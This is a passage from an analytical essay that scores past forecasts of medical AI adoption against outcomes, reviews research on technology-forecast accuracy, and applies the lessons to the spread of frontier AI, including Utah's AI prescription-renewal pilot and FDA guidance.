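| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Due | Result | Verdict |
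|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (Ginni Rometty), June 2017 | Watson to affect 20,000 cancer patients | End of 2017 | More than 42,000 "reached", by IBM's count | Held |
| IDC, list for 2016 | AI to find the best treatment for 50% of complex cancer patients | 2018 | In 2025, 41% of US hospitals used AI to recommend any treatment at all | Failed |
| Geoffrey Hinton, November 2016 | AI to outperform radiologists | 2021, or possibly 2026 | Better on narrow tasks by 2021, and on some broad ones by 2026 | Failed at five years, partly right at ten |
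| ABI Research, 2018 | AI to save hospitals $52bn | 2021 | World spending on medical AI was about $6.1bn | Almost certainly failed |
| IDC, list for 2018 | Productivity gains of 15–20% at nearly a fifth of healthcare organisations | 2021 | By one estimate, under 10% had fully integrated AI | Failed |
| Frost & Sullivan, January 2016 | Yearly sales of $6.66bn | 2021 | Another firm estimated $6.1bn, perhaps for different products | Cannot be judged |
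| Respondents to HIMSS Analytics, 2017 | 64% of organisations using AI | 2022 | Between 18.7% and 66% of US hospitals, depending on what counts | Cannot be judged |
| Signify Research, 2018 | Sales of imaging software above $2bn | 2023 | Just over $700m | Failed |
| Tractica, 2018 | Yearly sales above $34bn | 2025 | Estimates range from about $16bn to $37bn | Cannot be judged |
| Accenture, 2017 | AI could "potentially" save $150bn a year in the US | 2026 | No saving visible in national spending | Cannot be judged |

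The only forecast that held was an easy one. Rometty was predicting, six months ahead, a count that IBM kept itself. That count nearly doubled in the first half of 2018, and if it grew as fast in the second half of 2017, it was already about 21,000 when Rometty spoke. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that a forecaster can build an impressive record by making only easy forecasts. A fair comparison needs a baseline, such as a simple extension of the existing trend, and IBM's target was unambitious by that baseline.

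### Seven recurring errors

- Treating ability as use means concluding from what a machine can do that people will rely on it. Hinton did this by going from better image reading to the advice to stop training radiologists.
- Treating potential as prediction means presenting what a tool could save as what it will save. Accenture's $150 billion invited this reading because it had a year attached.
- Keeping the end value and steepening the growth rate means responding to slow sales by assuming faster growth later. Frost & Sullivan apparently did so between its 2016 and 2018 forecasts.
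- Changing what is counted means forecasting one quantity and reporting another. IBM forecast the patients Watson would "affect" and later reported the patients three products had "reached".
- Repeating one source until it looks like agreement is a mistake that readers and journalists make. *Fortune* presented what was evidently Frost & Sullivan's 2016 forecast as Accenture's.
- Assuming that today's kind of AI is the kind that will spread means choosing the future winner from the products already on sale. BIS Research's example of a personal health assistant was Babylon's app, but many patients turned to general chatbots instead.
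- Never returning to score the result means publishing a forecast and then moving on to the next one. Meticulous Research forecast $27.6 billion for the whole market in 2025 and later valued only medical imaging.

These errors affect forecasts in different ways. Treating what AI can do as what will be used, or an estimate of potential as a prediction, makes a forecast too high. Assuming that the kind of AI available at the time will be the kind that spreads can make it too low, because it leaves out later kinds. Changing what gets counted can make a forecast look better or worse, depending on the new definition.

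Failing to score old forecasts is probably the most damaging error, because it lets the others continue. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on research about when experts judge well, and one of the most important conditions is quick feedback on whether they were right. A market analyst who forecasts seven years ahead and never checks gets no feedback. Muehlhauser found that even the organisers of the best-known long-range forecasting studies had apparently never gone back to check them. Signify, which regularly estimated the imaging market, was an exception in medical AI.

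### Who pays for a large number

The customers for market reports include investors and companies that sell the technology or are thinking of selling it. A vendor can use a large forecast to raise money or win a budget from its directors. A small forecast is also harder to sell, since few people would pay to read about a market that will stay small.

But a motive to exaggerate isn't evidence of exaggeration. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), a study of why infrastructure projects cost more and deliver less than planned, suggests checking whether the errors mostly go one way. Simple mistakes should make forecasts too high in some cases and too low in others. Errors mostly in one direction are more likely to come from sincere over-optimism or a deliberate attempt to win approval.

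All five failures in the table were too high or too early, but the scoring rules guarantee that, because a forecast that proved too low counts as having held. By direction of error, five forecasts were too high, one (IBM's) was too low, and the other four could be counted in either direction.

That is some evidence of optimism, but it reveals little about motive. Hinton had no report to sell. The organisations in the HIMSS survey had no obvious reason to exaggerate their plans, yet they were probably a few years early. Signify sells to vendors, but it lowered its forecast twice. The best test for commercial bias would compare two forecasts of the same quantity, one from a firm that sells reports and one from somebody who doesn't, but the table contains no such pair.

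Professional forecasters also argue that accuracy is the wrong standard. John Vanston, chairman of the forecasting firm Technology Futures, wrote that a forecast is valuable if it leads to better decisions. He thought the best forecasts often don't come true, because decision makers act to prevent the outcome. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) also treats accuracy as desirable but not strictly necessary.

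This is a good defence of warnings. If a government trains more radiologists because it is told to expect a shortage, the forecast was useful even though the shortage never came. It is a poor defence of sales forecasts, because hardly anyone tries to stop a market from growing. A supplier that hired staff in 2018 to serve a $2 billion imaging market would have prepared for nearly three times the sales that Signify later measured. Vanston also sensibly says that it is better to be approximately right than precisely wrong, which is hard to reconcile with announcing a growth rate of 68.55%.

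### How accurate technology forecasts usually are

Technology forecasts are often wrong, including those about medical AI. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used numerical rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter horizons. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods were best at predicting when. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the larger project behind this work, in which analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and were able to check 1,055.

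Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favorable result. They collected 81 statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and asked ten senior army scientists how far each had come true. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked a panel to rate 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had forecast in 1967 for the rest of the century.

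| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, up to 10 years ahead | The event happened close to the forecast date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 or more years ahead | The same | 14% |
| Mullins | Technology, 10 or more years ahead | The same | 37% |
| *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* | 100 innovations, up to 33 years ahead | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
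| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, 20–30 years ahead | The technology existed, on average across assessments | 76% |

Much of the biggest difference in the table, between Kott and Perconti's 76% and the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long horizons, probably comes from the definition of success. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if a prototype had passed its tests, a company offered it for sale, or anyone was using it, even experimentally. They chose this standard because they thought measuring adoption mixes up a technology's maturity with market conditions.

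By their standard, a forecast that software would recommend cancer treatments by 2018 would count as entirely true, since IBM was already selling Watson for Oncology. IDC's forecast failed because it specified a share of patients. Some of the optimism about medical AI may therefore have come from people who were good at forecasting what engineers could build and assumed they could forecast its use equally well.

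The findings of Fye and colleagues and of Mullins are harder to reconcile. Mullins was one of Fye's co-authors and used the same 30% rule, but found a 37% success rate for long-range technology forecasts, compared with 14% in the Fye study. The two studies used mostly different documents, so the choice of documents apparently affects the success rate a lot. Mullins also found no significant difference between forecasts for 10 years, 11 to 20 years, and more than 20 years ahead. The 30% rule may partly explain this, because it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one.

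In both studies, accuracy varied with the forecasting method. Mullins found that 48% of forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded, against 16% of those based on expert opinion. Mullins calculated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, although Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, doubts that baseline. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 document, so the result may reflect that panel as much as experts in general. Still, it fits the record in medical AI, where Signify's forecast improved once the firm had a few years of sales to extrapolate, while Hinton's mistaken forecast was an expert's judgement.

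Accuracy also varies by subject. Kott and Perconti scored forecasts about collecting and processing information at 0.87 and forecasts about weapons, vehicles and protection at 0.65. The judges of the 1967 forecasts rated about 80% correct in computers and communications, but fewer than about half in every other field, including health. O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* cites a 1976 review by George Wise in which the share of correct forecasts ranged from 18% in housing to 78% in another field. Medical AI is a computing technology, but it spreads through hospitals, so a forecaster who relied on computing's good record may have used the wrong comparison.

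Forecasts about health care aren't always poor, however. Kott and Perconti describe a study of 18 scenarios for American mental health care, written in 1981. Forecasters expected half of them to happen and the other half not to, and by 2011 they had been right about 13. Coin tosses would do at least as well only about one time in 20. Kott and Perconti also cite TechCast, a project that forecasts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. It reported errors of only a few years for forecasts made ten years ahead, though it apparently relied on expert opinion to judge when a technology had reached that threshold.

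### Optimism in project estimates and AI predictions

The best evidence of systematic optimism comes from outside forecasting, in Flyvbjerg's research on large projects. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compared the estimated and actual costs and benefits of 2,062 public projects in 104 countries. The projects were of eight types, including railways, dams and roads. On average, railways cost 40% more than planned and carried 34% fewer passengers in their first year. No type had its costs overestimated or its benefits underestimated on average. The bias had not shrunk over the 86 years of data.

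The passenger figures are the closest parallel to AI adoption, since a railway, like an imaging program, can work as intended and still lack users. Bus rapid transit had the largest shortfall, at 58%. Sales of imaging software in 2023 fell 65% short of Signify's forecast. But benefits across all eight types of project came to 94% of planners' estimates, so forecasts of use are not always far too high. Flyvbjerg and Bester warn that their samples for benefits are small.

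Computer projects have a different pattern. *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2013) found an average cost overrun of 27% among 1,471 IT projects. One in six overran by 200% on average. Those projects alone add 33 percentage points to the sample's average, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average. The typical estimate was therefore fine, and a minority of disasters produced the whole average overrun. MD Anderson's contract with IBM was one such disaster. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, a later paper by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, found that IT carried more cost risk than any of 22 other kinds of project.

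Armstrong and Sotala studied predictions of AI itself. From a database of 257 statements going back to 1950, they took the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. The dates often differed by fifty years or more. Of the expert predictions, 21 of 62 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%), and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the two groups' predictions were indistinguishable. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

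The comparison between experts and non-experts was wrong because it relied on a misread spreadsheet column, as Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, not whether they were an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives the new shares. Among researchers working specifically on general AI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The tendency to place AI about two decades away mostly remains after the correction, although some of the groups are very small.

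Most of the medical forecasts in the table instead gave a date two to seven years ahead, soon enough to matter to a buyer or investor. Publishing data also helps others find errors. Grace could find the error because Armstrong and Sotala had posted their spreadsheet, whereas Accenture published no formula that anyone could correct.

### Testing Amara's law

Many people sum up the history of technology with a rule attributed to Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank. It holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the rule to 1978 and quotes a similar maxim that the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider published in 1965. Ridley writes in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that it isn't clear when or where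 Amara first said it.

Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives an economic explanation. In short-run predictions, forecasters overlook budgets, compatibility checks, training and users' routines. In long-run predictions, they overlook the combined effect of many small changes by different firms. One of its examples is VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists didn't mind the help with diagnosis, but they were enthusiastic about the coloured overlays, which persuaded reluctant patients to have their cavities filled. The company learned this only by working with dentists.

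A simpler explanation is that forecasters may expect steady growth when adoption follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose a forecaster expects a technology to gain 5 percentage points of users a year, so that half of all hospitals have it after ten years. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve that also reaches half in year ten, actual use might be about 5% in year five, compared with a forecast of 25%, and about 95% in year fifteen, compared with a forecast of 75%. The forecast is too high before year ten and too low afterwards, even if the forecaster was never overly enthusiastic. This explanation applies only to technologies that are eventually widely adopted.

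The short-run half of the rule fits medical AI well, since the five failed forecasts all came due within about five years and were all too high. Licklider's version fits less well, because he put the short run at one year and expected people to underestimate what could be done in five or ten.

The long-run half of Amara's law is harder to test because very few of the medical forecasts looked more than nine years ahead. Language models seem to support it, since by 2026 doctors were using them far more than almost anyone had predicted in 2018. But whether they count depends on how the technology is defined. If it is AI in general, forecasters overestimated early adoption and underestimated later adoption, as Amara said. If it is software that reads scans or Watson for Oncology, they also overestimated early adoption, but there has been no later boom, and Watson for Oncology did not last long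 enough to have one.

Studies of dates give little support to either half of the rule. Fye and colleagues found forecasters about as likely to predict an event too early as too late, and Mullins found the same for forecasts looking ten or more years ahead. If the rule held for dates, most long-range forecasts would have put events too late. But a predicted date can be compared with the actual one only if the event has happened, which was the case for 236 of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's analysis. Many of the remaining 187 were presumably too optimistic, although some were about quantities, such as population, that can end up above or below the forecast. Mullins also left out twelve forecasts whose dates were wrong by more than 23 years.

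The events that the 1964 expert panel predicted and that did happen came about six years earlier than forecast on average. A few seem to have come before the forecast itself, such as a light rocket weapon for soldiers, which the panel expected by 1984 although the bazooka dates from 1942. But about two-thirds of the panel's forecasts had not come true when Mullins checked. The panel was too cautious about some technologies and far too hopeful about others, and an average date would hide both errors. Amara's rule is best treated as a reminder that slow early adoption doesn't prove a technology unimportant.

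### What ten forecasts can't show

The ten forecasts in the table are not a random sample. People still quote Hinton because his prediction was striking and its failure was visible. A cautious forecast from 2016 that came true would have attracted much less attention. Muehlhauser makes a similar complaint about most arguments over long-range forecasting, in which believers list forecasts that look prescient and skeptics list embarrassing ones.

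Selection can also make honest forecasters look biased. Flyvbjerg and Bester point out that if governments build only the projects whose estimates look favorable, those projects will tend to have overestimated benefits, even if the estimates as a whole were balanced. The same could happen with market forecasts. If ten firms make unbiased guesses and journalists report the largest, the published figure will usually be too high.

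The opposite selection occurs when forecasters score their own forecasts. Hinesight, a futurist's blog, reports accuracy of about 67% for its author, colleagues and another futurist, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%. Both figures are well above the 37% that Mullins found for technology, although the forecasts and scoring rules differed.

The sample is also too small for firm conclusions. Of the six forecasts with a verdict, one held. Suppose that forecasts of medical AI are really as accurate as the technology forecasts that Fye and colleagues studied at horizons up to ten years, and succeed 38% of the time. The chance of seeing at most one success in six would be

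0.62⁶ + 6 × 0.38 × 0.62⁵ ≈ 0.27,

or about one in four. The table is therefore weak evidence that medical AI was harder to forecast than other technologies. Nor does the leniency of the scoring rule change the count of failures, since Mullins's 30% allowance wouldn't rescue any of the five.

The table also leaves out events that nobody forecast. Kott and Perconti call the same omission a serious limitation of their own study, because failing to foresee a technology can do as much harm as predicting one that never arrives. In medicine, the obvious missing entries are OpenEvidence and AI scribes, and adding them would make the forecasters' record worse.

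Hindsight makes it easy to judge these forecasts too harshly. A critic in 2026 knows that language models arrived and that Medicare was slow to pay for AI, and can choose a later measurement that makes an old forecast look foolish. In 2016, a forecaster could reasonably have expected hospitals to buy tools that worked. It is fairer to blame forecasters for not doing what they could have done at the time, such as defining the market, giving a range instead of a single figure, and saying when they would publish the result.

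## What the record implies for forecasting the spread of frontier AI

The past decade of medical AI suggests that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, will also spread slowly, but this inference depends on three premises: medical AI spread slowly relative to what it could do, the causes will persist as the technology improves, and other sectors are enough like medicine.

### What the slow spread was evidence of

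Medical AI did spread slowly for what it could do, at least in imaging and as measured by sales. But the software could do less than its test results suggested, as happened with Google's eye-screening program in Thailand and Epic's sepsis score in Michigan. Some hospitals that didn't buy were probably right about the product. To that extent, the record implies that better products would spread faster.

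The same claim is false for language models. About 40% of American doctors used OpenEvidence in June 2026, about two and a half years after it had only a few hundred users.

It is harder to judge whether the causes will persist, because the tools that spread quickly were both more capable and easier to start using than those that spread slowly. Comparing two uses of similar technology helps a little. In the American Medical Association's surveys, the share of doctors who used AI to summarise research tripled between 2024 and 2026, while the share who used it to assist with diagnosis rose by only five percentage points. Doctors can use the same chatbot for both, so price and permission don't explain the difference. They may want less help with diagnosis, or they may be reluctant to rely on software for judgements they are accountable for. A better model would do little about the first reason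 and might only slowly overcome the second.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) make the best-known argument for slow diffusion. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. They distinguish four stages: the invention of new methods, product development, adoption by people and firms, and diffusion, which may require new laws and new ways of organising work. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden improvement in what models can do need not produce a sudden change in their effects.

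Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread most slowly where errors can do serious harm. In earlier work they compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. They think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to test a complex model under every condition in which it will be used.

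Epic's sepsis score is the main medical example for the argument that serious errors slow the spread of AI, but it supports only half of that argument. The score did perform worse in hospitals than in the developer's tests, but hospitals had already adopted it widely by the time outsiders found this out, and the FDA didn't regulate it. Serious errors slow adoption when someone has both the duty and the power to check for them, and nobody outside the hospitals had both.

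Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between access and use is better supported. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Doctors' use of OpenEvidence is similar. The average user asks about two questions per working day, which would take a little over 1% of an eight-hour day if each took three minutes.

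In September 2025 they published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. As evidence, they cited American Medical Association surveys in which the share of doctors using AI for help with diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. That share grew faster afterwards, but still modestly. Their reading of the surveys gave no reason to expect that doctors' use of AI to summarize research would grow much faster, as it did.

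### Replies to the argument

AI capability now improves much faster than it did when hospitals were considering the first imaging tools. On the hard radiology cases in the RadLE test, the best AI score rose from 30% to more than 50% in two months. If poor accuracy was a major reason for slow adoption, it may not remain one for long. But rapid change can also delay careful buyers, because a hospital that spends a year testing one version may find that the supplier has replaced it, and then has to decide whether the results still apply.

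General-purpose systems also need less adaptation, because one program can replace dozens of narrow tools that hospitals would otherwise buy and connect separately. Hospitals still need to check the system on their own patients, and checking it for the 146 conditions that DAMO RADAR covers takes more work than checking it for one.

AI can do some of the integration work. According to *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Kapoor and Narayanan on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, wrote about 90% of its own code. Connecting a product to a hospital's records is partly programming, so this cost should fall. But the hospital would still have to sign a contract, and Medicare would still have to be persuaded to create a billing code.

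Kapoor and Narayanan argue that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so AI can't overcome them by improving its own design. They add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't the bottleneck. The results for AI scribes partly fit this pattern, since doctors who saved time on notes saw only about half an extra patient a week.

Kapoor and Narayanan make the same argument in reply to Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI soon becomes superhuman. Alexander thinks the main disagreement is over whether AI will improve itself. Kapoor and Narayanan don't think self-improvement would remove the outside limits, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. This concession matters because self-improving AI might find ways around obstacles that have held back every earlier technology, and the medical record includes no such system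 to learn from.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that generative AI spread faster than personal computers, since a computer cost far more and its owners may have used it more. The LessWrong reply also argues that social media, search and smartphones, which took off in years rather than decades, are better comparisons. It adds that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted".

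That is a fair objection to calling AI normal, but it hardly matters for a forecast of how fast AI will spread, which has to account for institutions as well as technology. The reply even grants that Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Much of the dispute is therefore about how important AI will eventually be, and the medical record has little bearing on that.

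Doctors' fast uptake of language models is the strongest evidence against a general rule of slow diffusion, because errors in medicine can seriously harm patients. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that much of doctors' use is mundane, such as transcribing notes. That reply was stronger in 2025 than it is now. About half of the questions clinicians ask OpenEvidence concern clinical decisions, although a clinician still makes each decision.

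### Two speeds

The evidence fits two speeds of adoption better than one. AI spreads quickly when an individual can start using it as an assistant and remains responsible for the result, and slowly when an organisation has to get a system authorised, find someone to pay for it, and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. OpenEvidence is the clearest example of fast adoption, and imaging software and autonomous eye screening are the clearest of slow adoption.

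Hospitals adopt AI faster when it comes from a software supplier they already use, as Epic's sepsis score and generative AI in records systems showed. Forecasters of frontier AI's spread should therefore find out which AI features the large software suppliers plan to turn on.

The two-speed account implies that AI acting with little supervision should spread slowly even when it works well. Events in 2026 have begun to test this prediction.

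### Automated prescription renewal in Utah

In January 2026 Utah let an AI system made by Doctronic renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes this as the first state-approved programme in the country in which AI can legally take part in such decisions. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it.

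*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the programme covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, hypertension and depression, and that doctors review the system's output for the first 250 patients. Utah's laws on unprofessional conduct would have been an obstacle, so the state agreed not to enforce them against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract on safety and privacy. Such arrangements last one to three years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

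The evidence that persuaded the state was about diagnosing and treating urgent-care patients rather than deciding whether someone should stay on a drug. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a study, released by Doctronic in July 2025, of its system's performance in urgent-care video consultations. The system reached the same diagnosis as human clinicians in four out of five consultations and chose a matching treatment plan in 99%. Deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug is probably easier than diagnosing a new illness, but it depends on other information, such as recent test results and other prescriptions. Agreement with clinicians was also the main measure in studies of Watson for Oncology, where it gave little indication of whether patients did better.

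In May, Utah published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For every 100 requests, doctors would therefore have objected to six or seven renewals, and another 28 requests would still have needed some other decision. It is unclear how many of the objections concerned patients' safety. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review.

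Doctors were still checking the system's work when these results came out, either because it had not yet handled 250 patients or because the state or the company had kept the doctors on for longer. Either way, the programme was not yet autonomous, though many people described it that way.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board also objected. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the board wrote to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in April, and Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) says that the board felt blindsided. In May the office examined whether to require the pilot to have access to patients' existing health records. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) rightly compares the benefits of access with what prescribers across the American health system routinely know when they renew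 a drug. Requiring access would probably make the system safer, but it would also introduce the integration problem that Doctronic had avoided.

This case mostly supports the two-speed account. Patients request renewals directly, so no hospital had to buy anything, and the state suspended the rules that stood in the way. Yet after five months the system was working only on a small scale and under supervision. Permission came quickly, though. About six months passed between Doctronic's study and the state's announcement, and Vara received its European certificate for reporting normal mammograms without a radiologist in September of the same year. If regulators keep granting such permissions, authorisation may become a smaller obstacle than it was for earlier tools, and payment and responsibility will matter more.

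### The FDA's position in 2026

American federal rules also treat assistants and autonomous systems differently. A 2016 exemption covers software that advises doctors. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the software must meet four conditions, which include letting doctors check the basis of its advice and not analysing medical images or signals. A literature service for doctors can meet these conditions, but a system that acts by itself seems to fail them.

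The FDA made the route easier for AI that assists clinicians in January 2026, when it revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency will ease enforcement for certain software that gives a professional a single diagnosis or treatment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA did not seek public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), sees the FDA as open to generative AI that helps write clinical notes, but finds its view of the full range of such tools unclear.

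At the end of 2026, the FDA was still seeking input on how to regulate generative AI that does count as a medical device. In an August discussion paper, which Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) describes in detail, it proposed rating a product's risk on two scales: how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The first scale runs from offering information, through directing an action and acting under supervision, to acting with full autonomy. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives prescribing medication as an example of full autonomy.

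The FDA is also considering tests modelled on how doctors qualify. A product would first undergo standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. The company would then confirm the results in conditions closer to practice, for instance by running the software alongside doctors without letting it affect care. Periodic re-testing would follow, because a generative system's behaviour can drift even when nobody deliberately changes it.

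The most important idea for a forecaster is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would shorten the wait for authorisation but give hospitals and companies more work later. Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, says the agency has suggested this trade before but been reluctant to make it.

None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible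 for safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own products. If the groups succeed, hospitals will have one less reason to hesitate to adopt these devices, but developers will have a new reason to hesitate to sell them.

Assistants are exempt on the assumption that doctors check what the software recommends. A busy doctor who approves nearly every suggestion without reading it is in effect using an autonomous system, and no regulator has to authorise the change. AI could come to make many medical decisions this way without showing up in a forecast of autonomous products. Measuring this would require records of how often doctors change or reject the software's recommendations.

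### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Newer forecasts repeat some of the old errors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment is a good quantity to forecast because governments publish it every month. But Amodei said only that this "could" happen, so his forecast can be defended in the same way as Accenture's $150 billion. American unemployment was below 5% in May 2026, according to figures that Kapoor and Narayanan cite, which is evidence against only the early end of the one-to-five-year range.

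Kapoor and Narayanan's own forecast has the opposite bias and a similar weakness. They predict that slow diffusion "will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks", but give no date or threshold for slowness. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would be much like 2025. That answer could be proved wrong, though people could argue for a long time about whether it had been. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. This is more modest than a market forecast for 2033, but a hospital can't use it to plan its next decade.

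The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares the accuracy of human and AI forecasters, has made a prediction that is easier to check because it specifies a quantity, a date and a method of scoring. *AI is not normal technology* reports that language models have already passed the median member of the public at forecasting, and that a straight-line projection has them matching "superforecasters", the people with the best records, by mid-2027. The prediction also extrapolates from measured results, a method that succeeded more often than expert opinion in Mullins's study of older forecasts. But it covers only ability, and concluding from it that governments will rely on AI forecasts by mid-2027 would repeat Hinton's mistake of inferring adoption from ability.

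Market-research firms have changed their forecasting least. Grand View Research's forecast for medical AI in 2033 assumes almost the same growth rate that Frost & Sullivan announced in 2016, and whether that forecast proves accurate may depend mainly on who measures the market. McKinsey's latest estimate of AI's value to American health care again gives only the potential value.

The best forecasts of adoption over the next year or so may be the plans of the people who will use the tools. Hospitals' plans for generative AI were nearly right after a year, though the plans from 2017 were far off after two. For longer periods, forecasters need some way to include the steps that buyers haven't yet thought about.

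### A forecast in stages

One way to forecast the spread of frontier AI is to split it into stages and give each a probability. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology* for a World Bank conference, Narayanan separates methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Medicine needs a finer division because a lack of either permission or payment can stop a product that works.

One example is the forecast that AI will handle at least a quarter of prescription renewals at a particular American health system by the end of 2030. In one version the software renews prescriptions by itself, and in the other it prepares each renewal for a doctor to approve. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each assumes the earlier stages have succeeded.

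| Stage | What has to happen | Software renews by itself | Software prepares, doctor approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works locally | It is accurate enough on this system's patients | 80% | 80% |
| Permitted | The law allows this use | 50% | 95% |
| Paid for | The health system or an insurer will pay | 60% | 90% |
| Integrated | It can read the records and send orders to pharmacies | 70% | 85% |
| Used routinely | It handles a quarter of renewals | 60% | 70% |
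| All five | | 10% | 41% |

For the software that acts by itself, the calculation is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10.

Someone who forecast routine use from the 80% chance that the technology works would overestimate the probability of routine use eightfold. The error is easy to make because no single stage is very unlikely to succeed. Signify Research made a similar error in 2018, when it named four obstacles to sales of imaging software and expected all of them to be overcome. If each had an independent 80% chance of being overcome in time, the chance of overcoming all four was 41%.

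In the table, a better model that raised the first figure from 80% to 99% would increase the result only from 10% to 12%. The case for faster spread therefore depends on frontier AI improving the later stages too. Suppose AI does much of the integration work, raising that stage to 90%, and stronger evidence persuades regulators, raising permission to 70%. The result is then about 22%, roughly double the original.

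Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can make a forecast too low. People rarely give any stage more than 90%, so a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Some stages can also be skipped, as when doctors used chatbots that no hospital had paid for. And the stages are linked. A regulator's approval may persuade an insurer to pay, so the probability of payment should be higher once approval is given, and multiplying separate guesses would miss this.

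Permission to use the software would probably come to many health systems at once, so a 10% chance for one system also doesn't mean that 10% of systems will be using it. With these figures, there is a 50% chance that none of them can use it and a 50% chance that about a fifth of them do. Reporting only the 10% average would leave out the most important uncertainty, which is whether permission comes at all.

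The probability of each stage depends on the date. If each had a 95% chance by some much later year, the product would be 77%. So someone can give low odds for 2030 and still think that software will eventually renew most prescriptions.

### Where medicine is a poor guide

Software development is the clearest contrast with medicine. A programmer needs no licence, can usually test an AI tool's output within minutes and can undo most mistakes. The employer also pays for the tool and keeps the benefit, whereas the savings from a hospital's purchase may go to an insurer. Coding tools have spread fast, as one would expect from the two-speed account.

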